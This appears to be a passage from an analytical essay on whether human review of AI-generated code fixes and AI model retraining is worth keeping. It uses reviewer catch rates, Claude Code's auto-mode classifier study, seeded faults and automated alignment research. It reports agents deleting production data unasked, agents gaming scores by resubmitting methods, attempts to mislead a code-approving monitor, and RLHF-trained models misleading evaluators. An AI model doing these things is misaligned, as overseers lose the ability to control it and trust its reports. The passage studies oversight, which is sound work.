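Ratings can still help a team decide which fixes to review again, and they are easy enough to collect for every fix. For that purpose, they only have to be lower on average for wrong fixes than for correct ones. Eladawy's participants rated wrong suggestions lower than correct ones, so ratings of code can give some indication that a fix is wrong even when people go on to submit it.

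People's ratings become more informative when the AI conveys its own doubts. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that people's AUC would rise from about 0.59–0.60 to 0.65–0.69 if explanations sounded unsure whenever the model's confidence was low. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and they chose cut-offs that gave good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for normal explanations.

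The better ratings didn't lead to better answers. Participants could tell more often which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct them. This matters less for code review, where a reviewer can pass a doubtful fix to someone with more expertise.

Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 fixes, 50 of them wrong, and an expert has time to recheck the 200 with the lowest ratings. If the ratings of right and wrong fixes follow bell curves with equal spread, the expert's pile would contain about this many wrong fixes:

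| AUC of the ratings | Wrong fixes among the 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 10 |
| 0.59 (people with normal explanations) | 15 |
| 0.69 (people told how sure the model was) | 21 |
| 0.75 (the model's own confidence) | 26 |

At an AUC of 0.69, the ratings would more than double the number of wrong fixes the expert finds in the same time. But the model's own confidence would do better, so a team with a good confidence score should check whether its reviewers' ratings add anything to it. The other 800 fixes would still contain 29 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6% compared with 5% overall. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't justify accepting those 800 without reading them.

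To use ratings this way, a team should ask reviewers only how likely the fix is to be correct, and ask about certainty or autonomy separately if needed. Reviewers should rate each fix before seeing a colleague's rating. The team should compare each rating with others from the same reviewer, and repeat the analysis after a major change to the tool, because the new version may make different mistakes.

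The team also has to recheck a random sample of the highly rated fixes. In the example, 29 of the 50 wrong fixes are outside the 200 with the lowest ratings, so an expert who rechecked only those 200 would miss more than half of the tool's mistakes. Of the 50 wrong fixes, these 29 are the ones reviewers were most confident in and most need to hear about to improve their ratings.

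## Whether high approval rates justify removing review

If reviewers approve almost every fix, a team may wonder why it pays them to look. The argument for stopping has four steps:

1. Reviewers approve nearly everything the tool proposes.
2. Review therefore stops few mistakes.
3. An automatic check would stop at least as many.
4. The team can therefore drop the review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence for this kind of argument. It explains why an automatic check would replace most permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The evidence is about the commands an agent runs while it works, so it applies only indirectly to automated fixes.

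### Commands and fixes

An agent fixing a bug may need to install a library, delete files or send data to another machine. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most such actions. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides instead. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

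A command takes effect immediately, while a proposed fix waits in a pull request. A command's danger is also often visible in its text, as when it deletes a database, but a wrong fix that passes the tests may look fine line by line, as the Django patch did.

Auto mode also does little to check fixes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, two of the customers in the August article, run auto mode but still have engineers review the finished pull requests. Anthropic's case for removing approval prompts therefore depends partly on people reviewing the code afterwards.

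How people treat commands also seems to be a poor guide to how they treat code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers are self-reported and the sample wasn't representative.

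### Approving nearly everything

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the March article. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply approve whatever they're shown.

Unlike a command, a plan describes the work in ordinary language, and changing it early can save a lot of effort later. A user may also reject a reasonable plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a catch rate. It does show that an approval rate depends heavily on what people have to approve.

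Reviewers often withhold approval from a large share of AI-written code. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers in METR's study would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, they approved only 42% of the time. Most of their other reviews were comments without a verdict.

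The 97% also covers only the prompts that users saw. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all, which strengthens the case for auto mode but not for dropping a review that people do carry out.

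Even an accurate approval rate of 97% wouldn't show that review stops few dangerous commands, because the rejected 3% could include all of them or none. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Researchers can measure how often reviewers approve dangerous commands only by showing them commands already known to be dangerous.

### One planted command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands:

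| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. (Anthropic published the totals, the 800 and the 6. The other cells are calculated from these.)

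The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5% of these (six of 116), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116.

This is strong evidence that the prompts stopped little in that setting, since chance can't explain a gap of 75 points among so many testers. But the study tested one surprise in an otherwise ordinary session, which is when people are most likely to miss an error. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

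Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could a difference between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Choosing the dangerous command's position at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

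### Whether reviewers become less careful with code

Yu and colleagues looked for a similar decline in code review. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

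Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were good would still inspect the code as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on how many faults reviewers find as well as how hard they look, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if every reviewer read just as carefully. All four of the main agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the figures are consistent with weaker review but don't show that it happened.

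### Results with clearer prompts

People can catch far more than 13.6% of bad actions in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of these excessive actions. A design with automatic review stopped about 54%, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

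The task was probably easier than the one Anthropic's testers faced because bad actions were common and the prompts described everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A command often gives no such description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

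A low catch rate may therefore be a reason to improve the prompt instead of removing the person. Yan's participants and tasks differed too much from Anthropic's to show how much a better prompt would help a developer.

### Whether the automatic check stops as much

A catch rate of 89% is impressive only if the classifier doesn't also block many safe commands. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either the classifier or the testers in the tester study. According to the March article, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, which suggests that it doesn't catch dangerous commands just by blocking everything. But Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, and a stricter version could catch more dangerous commands and also block more safe ones.

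The August article also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The number of blocks can't show that because it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct, just as a reviewer's number of rejections doesn't show how many of the rejected fixes were wrong.

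The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's real mistakes. The classifier checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a dangerous command that researchers swapped in may have little to do with the task. An agent's own mistake can look like a sensible next step. The March article reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, a rough 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30%.

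Employees had noticed some of those 52 actions and refused to approve them. Human review therefore supplied some of the examples that Anthropic used to test the review's replacement. A company that drops human review loses that source of examples and has to find its agents' mistakes in other ways.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found much worse results on tasks where the user's intent was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives auto mode's miss rate as 81% across 128 such scenarios. Much of that came from file edits, which the classifier never saw. The result shows that a miss rate measured on one set of actions can be far too low for another, but the scenarios were designed to be unusually hard, so the figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

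Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts most of Anthropic's argument. He agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, because people get tired of confirming things (Willison, 2026). But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the harmful commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells the product, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

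For fixes, there is weaker evidence that an automatic check stops at least as much as human review does. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Their low cost is a better argument for using them. Reviews cost about nine cents each on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and about half a cent with Haiku 5.5, not counting the computers that ran them. At those prices, a team can easily add an AI reviewer and keep all its human reviewers.

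### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Such harm was more common in the manual sessions at every level of severity.

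Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people's own projects. But users chose their mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users were already choosing it for such work, manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm whether or not approvals helped.

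Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 auto mode ones. With Anthropic's percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would be much better. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to tell which case applies.

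The grading also relies on a model to infer what the user wanted. The model might treat a click on "approve" differently from no approval, which would bias the comparison between modes. Errors that affect both modes equally would matter little. A study could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning willing users to a mode, grading a random sample of all their sessions, and having people check some of the grades.

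### Fewer reviews that matter more

Even if an automatic check stops more than tired people do, a team need not remove people altogether. It could instead ask them about fewer actions and make each request easier to judge. Anthropic's advice is similar. Its August article still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its March article says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

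Users seem to want a similar division. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval for work that involves other teams.

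For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. They recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether an action is reversible. They also warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. For example, a tool that stops requiring approval for database changes after the user has approved 20 in a row could be relying on the approvals the user thought about least.

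In one simulation, sending every action to a reviewer let more dangerous ones through than sending only the riskiest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and becomes less reliable with each one after that. The test used 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only the 64% it rated riskiest, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in real people, so the result shows only that more review can be worse if reviewers tire in this way.

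Reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself. In another part of Yan's experiment, people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money: allow it, forbid it or decide each time. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those asked about everything. They had chosen to decide each time for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

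An approval request can also give the reviewer better information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also replaced some of the project's source code with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, and a person who saw only the command would have had little reason to object. Another approval system first ran the command in an isolated copy, listed its effects in a report, and then blocked it. That system used a model as the approver, but the reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, so a person could read one too.

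A team could accept automated formatting fixes after an automatic check and reserve its reviewers' time for login code, database changes and anything hard to undo. It could use the break-even rule to decide which fixes to review, but it would need an error rate for each kind of fix, and it may be tempted to infer that rate from a long run of approvals.

### What 300 approvals can prove

Suppose reviewers have approved 300 fixes in a row. If they catch every wrong fix, this is good evidence that the tool rarely makes mistakes. When a share $e$ of fixes is wrong, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent fixes is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

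$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 fixes, this is about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that.

But reviewers miss some wrong fixes. If they catch a share $s$ of them, a fix is both wrong and rejected with probability $es$, so the run of approvals puts a limit on $es$ instead of $e$. The limit on the error rate becomes approximately

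$$e_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

| Catch rate | Highest error rate consistent with 300 straight approvals |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 20% |

The 13.6% catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers, and the 5% from those testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Catch rates for fixes could be quite different, but a team that hasn't measured its own can't assume the first row applies to it. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would have to approve about 2,200 fixes in a row to bring the limit down to 1%. If they approve without reading, the catch rate is zero and no number of approvals can show that the fixes are good.

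The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If the 300 fixes came in 12 pull requests of 25, and the tool gets either all or none of the fixes in a request wrong, the team has seen only 12 independent results. The upper limit on the tool's error rate would then be about 22%, even if reviewers caught every error.

### Correcting the rejection rate

Most reviewers reject some fixes, and a team that knows how accurate its reviewers are can use their rejection rate to estimate the tool's error rate. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978.

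Reviewers reject both wrong fixes and correct ones. With $q$ for the rejection rate and $f$ for the false-rejection rate,

$$q = es + (1-e)f.$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Reviewer A rejected 6.8% of the fixes, caught 60% of the wrong ones and rejected 4% of the correct ones. The formula gives

$$e = \frac{0.068-0.04}{0.60-0.04} = 5\%,$$

which is the tool's true error rate. But if the team doesn't know A's catch rate and assumes 20%, the estimate becomes $0.028/0.16$, or 17.5%. The same 68 rejections can therefore make the tool look more than three times as bad.

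Misjudging the false-rejection rate also distorts the estimate. If the team uses A's true catch rate of 60% but assumes that A rejects 6% of correct fixes instead of the true 4%, the estimate falls to 1.5%. When most of a tool's fixes are correct, a small error in this rate has a large effect.

Neither this correction nor any other can work for a reviewer who can't tell right fixes from wrong ones, because that reviewer's verdicts contain no information about the error rate. Reviewer B had a catch rate of 6% and a false-rejection rate of 6.8%, so the formula's denominator is close to zero. If the team overestimated B's catch rate by only one percentage point, the formula would give an error rate of about −27%, which is impossible.

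### Seeded faults

A team can measure reviewers' catch rate by deliberately putting wrong fixes into the queue. Airport X-ray screening software does something similar. It occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners know this happens, but not which bags will contain a fake weapon. Anthropic's tester study used the same idea with a command.

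For code, the seeded faults should resemble the mistakes the tool actually makes. The best ones may be fixes that the team once merged and later had to undo. Patches that pass a project's original tests but fail stronger ones are another source. Each seeded fix should arrive in the usual form, with the usual explanation and passing tests, or reviewers will learn to recognise it. The system must also keep seeded fixes from being merged when a reviewer approves them. Afterwards, the reviewer should find out that the fix was a test and what was wrong with it, feedback that ordinary review rarely gives.

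If reviewer A catches 30 of 50 seeded faults, the catch rate is 60%, with a rough 95% interval from 46% to 74%. Putting those limits into the correction gives an error rate between about 4% and 7%, before counting uncertainty about the other rates. This range rules out the 17.5% from the earlier assumption.

The estimate is more reliable if it combines A's catch rate with a second expert's check of A's rejections, because this avoids guessing how often A rejects correct fixes. If the second expert confirms that 30 of the fixes A rejected were wrong, and A catches 60% of wrong fixes, the tool must have produced about 50 wrong fixes.

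Seeded faults that are too easy make both the reviewers and the tool look better than they are. If A caught 90% of the seeded faults but only 60% of real ones, the correction would put the tool's error rate at 3.3% instead of 5%. Adding faults also makes wrong fixes more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is useful if the team keeps seeding faults, but the catch rate may fall below the measured one if it stops.

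### Auditing applied fixes

Seeded faults measure how well reviewers catch wrong fixes. To estimate how many wrong fixes were applied anyway, a team can have an expert carefully audit a random sample of applied fixes. If the expert can catch 90% of wrong fixes and finds none in a sample of 300, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 1.1% of the applied fixes are wrong. This is about as much evidence as 2,000 approvals from reviewers who catch 13.6% of wrong fixes.

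The sample has to be random for the result to describe all the fixes. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This is a good way to find careless review, but it would give a misleading estimate of how often applied fixes are wrong. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions has a similar limitation, because it leaves out any harm the safety systems failed to flag.

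A team should also record what happens to each fix later, such as whether someone reverts it, rewrites it or traces an outage to it. These records can reveal errors that even a careful expert would miss in the code. But collecting them takes time, and they are more likely to include failures that are easy to notice, so a fix that quietly weakens security may look successful for years. Many teams also don't keep such records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

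A team can most directly learn whether review is worth keeping by skipping it for some fixes. It could choose a type of fix whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, randomly send half of those fixes through review, and apply the other half after only the automatic checks. It would then compare how many wrong fixes from each half end up in the code. Because nobody rejects fixes in the unreviewed half, the team could also see how the tool performs without reviewers' decisions hiding some of the outcomes.

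For reviewers like A and B, the comparison would give the team a good reason to keep A's reviews. Dropping B's reviews would barely reduce accuracy, but about one in 20 applied fixes would still be wrong.

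## Automated fixes to the behaviour of AI models

Automated fixes can also correct the behaviour of an AI model. For example, a chatbot may answer a factual question correctly, then abandon the answer as soon as the user objects. Agreeing with users at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy. It doesn't come from a faulty line of code, so the usual fix is more training. In an automated fix, software chooses a training method, assembles examples of better answers and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

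A reviewer can read the training program and all the examples but still can't tell how the retrained model will behave. Comparing the old and new weights doesn't help, because nobody can work out how a model behaves from billions of numbers. The reviewer has to rely on tests of the retrained model.

The effect of a behavioural fix is also statistical. Retraining might cut the share of sycophantic answers from 68% to 42%, and whether that counts as a correct fix depends on the pass mark. Rare failures are especially hard to test for. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of showing no failures.

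### A3: from one bad answer to a retrained model

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent of the same name that needs only one example of bad behaviour to start. It forms a hypothesis about what in the user's message triggered the failure, then invents variations on that hypothesis. For each one, it writes 20 queries that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. In the sycophancy dataset, the user rejects a correct answer in a harmful query and corrects a real mistake in a harmless one. Without the harmless queries, a model that never changed its answer would look perfect, just as a reviewer who rejects every fix would look perfect if tested only on bad fixes.

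A3 checks how the model responds to each batch of queries before writing the next. After ten rounds it has 50 to 60 hypotheses, and it reserves about a tenth of them, chosen to differ from the rest, for a final test. It then retrains the model, mixing in ordinary training data to preserve the model's other abilities, and repeats this 30 times with different settings and data mixtures. The goals are a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, and as few needlessly defensive answers to harmless queries as possible. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the answers.

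A3 reduced sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to 5.3% on the reserved queries, but only from 68.0% to 42.0% on a benchmark written by other researchers. Although the two tests use different questions and their figures aren't directly comparable, a team with only A3's own queries would have thought the problem nearly solved. The capability scores barely changed, though one of them (52.9% before and 52.4% after) has an error margin of 2.5 points, which is too wide to confirm that the loss stayed within the 1% limit.

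Settings that work for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues reused settings from Qwen on Llama-3.1-8B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of the training budget to ordinary data, but then reduced sycophancy by only slightly more than two points. A reviewer couldn't easily have predicted either result from the training examples.

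### The automated alignment researchers

A3 mainly varies the data and settings of one training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents that also choose the method. They built these agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, on Claude Opus 4.8.

Work on each failure begins with a literature review by four AI agents. Five automated researchers then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

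1. The agent reads the review and the other agents' results, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. One AI monitor reads the code to check that it doesn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The approved program trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result for the other agents.

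The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. On a benchmark where 1 is perfect,

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A method that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across them, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score of 26% implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

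The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
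| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
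| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In the deception experiments, the model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia but might give a different answer when a user offered a $200 tip for the answer they wanted. The best method trained the model to give the same answer with and without such pressure. It used 2,000 to 2,600 examples, including pairs that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones.

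Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced researchers. This compares the best of about 150 attempts in each run with the average human proposal. According to Anthropic, the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. Both relied on the same core idea. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't test or revise it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

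### What the checks could detect

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model converses with the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst moment from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

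These checks are valuable because a fix can score well on one benchmark and still fail on others, much like a code patch that is plausible but wrong. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimise, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2% of it on a second and widened it by 12% on a third.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score doesn't always mean a safer model. On deception, the top-ranked method scored 5.7 in the Petri conversations, where lower is better, while a mid-ranked method scored 5.4. The difference could be chance, but the extra optimisation brought no visible benefit. On prompt injection, it improved the score slightly, from 2.5 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these failures, so they can't say whether further optimisation generally stops helping.

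The capability tests were much weaker. They covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions. A method failed only if its margin of error fell entirely below the untrained model's, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be chance, but a drop in all ten suggests a real decline, even though the methods were tested on the same questions. Anthropic states in its summary that the methods didn't degrade capabilities, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Chen and colleagues say only that the tests rule out a collapse.

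A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, but the researchers excluded it under their rules because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. The best submission allowed under the rules scored 22.

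Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. In this experiment the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks and simulated conversations only approximate real use, and that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. They note that the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

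### What people reviewed

In both projects, people mostly reviewed the tests and left the individual fixes to software. A3's creators set its goals and chose the failures, but they describe no human approval of the finished fixes. In the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before admitting it. Even if all 25 labels were correct, up to about 11% of the benchmark's labels could still be wrong, by the same calculation used for a run of approvals.

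AI monitors decided which methods could run. The short papers were meant to let a person understand and check each method, but neither team reports how often people accepted the methods or how confident they were in them, so the results can't show whether a human reviewer would have recognised a bad method.

After each run, another monitor looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, just as a reviewer's rejection rate leaves out any bad fixes the reviewer missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but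 warns that future models may not.

### Why an AI agent's errors may be harder to catch

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that people would notice when automated safety research goes wrong. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make each new model safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

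Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a deception benchmark reveals about a model in real use. They expect an AI agent's mistakes on these tasks to be harder to spot than a human researcher's, mainly because of optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

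Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never think to look for it. If a team tests its reviewers by planting faults copied from human errors, it won't discover that they miss mistakes like this.

Future agents may justify their solutions with concepts that people can't understand, and extra time wouldn't help reviewers judge these solutions. Chen's agents are far from this point. They used one published technique in 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, although the methods grew more complex during each run.

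Agents that share weights and training data may also share blind spots. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if all ten depend on a single assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 10%. Chen's study has some of this overlap because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to rush.

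Chen and colleagues reply that automating fixes is comparatively safe when the failures are measurable. In the first version of their study, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they wrote that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance determine this, and they no longer called them objective. The change is justified, because people chose the benchmarks and AI models score some of them.

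The reply is still persuasive for failures with several good, independent tests. A benchmark applies the same standard to the 150th method as to the first, and a hidden one can expose a method that exploits the others. But someone has to decide whether the benchmarks cover the behaviour that matters, which is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. In many fields, later experience corrects errors in such judgements, but they warn that for a very capable model the correction could come only after a developer has released something dangerous.

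### Training models on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation pressure from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. They used two small models that are now old, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and could run the program on their own test cases.

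After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output. With one version of the question-answering training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. They misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. In programming, the share of wrong programs they caught fell by 18 percentage points. The trained model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for, and its wrong programs could still pass the evaluators' own tests.

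Wen and colleagues had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they trained the model by rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests rather than using human ratings. The result is therefore relevant to repair agents, which also revise their work until a set of tests passes.

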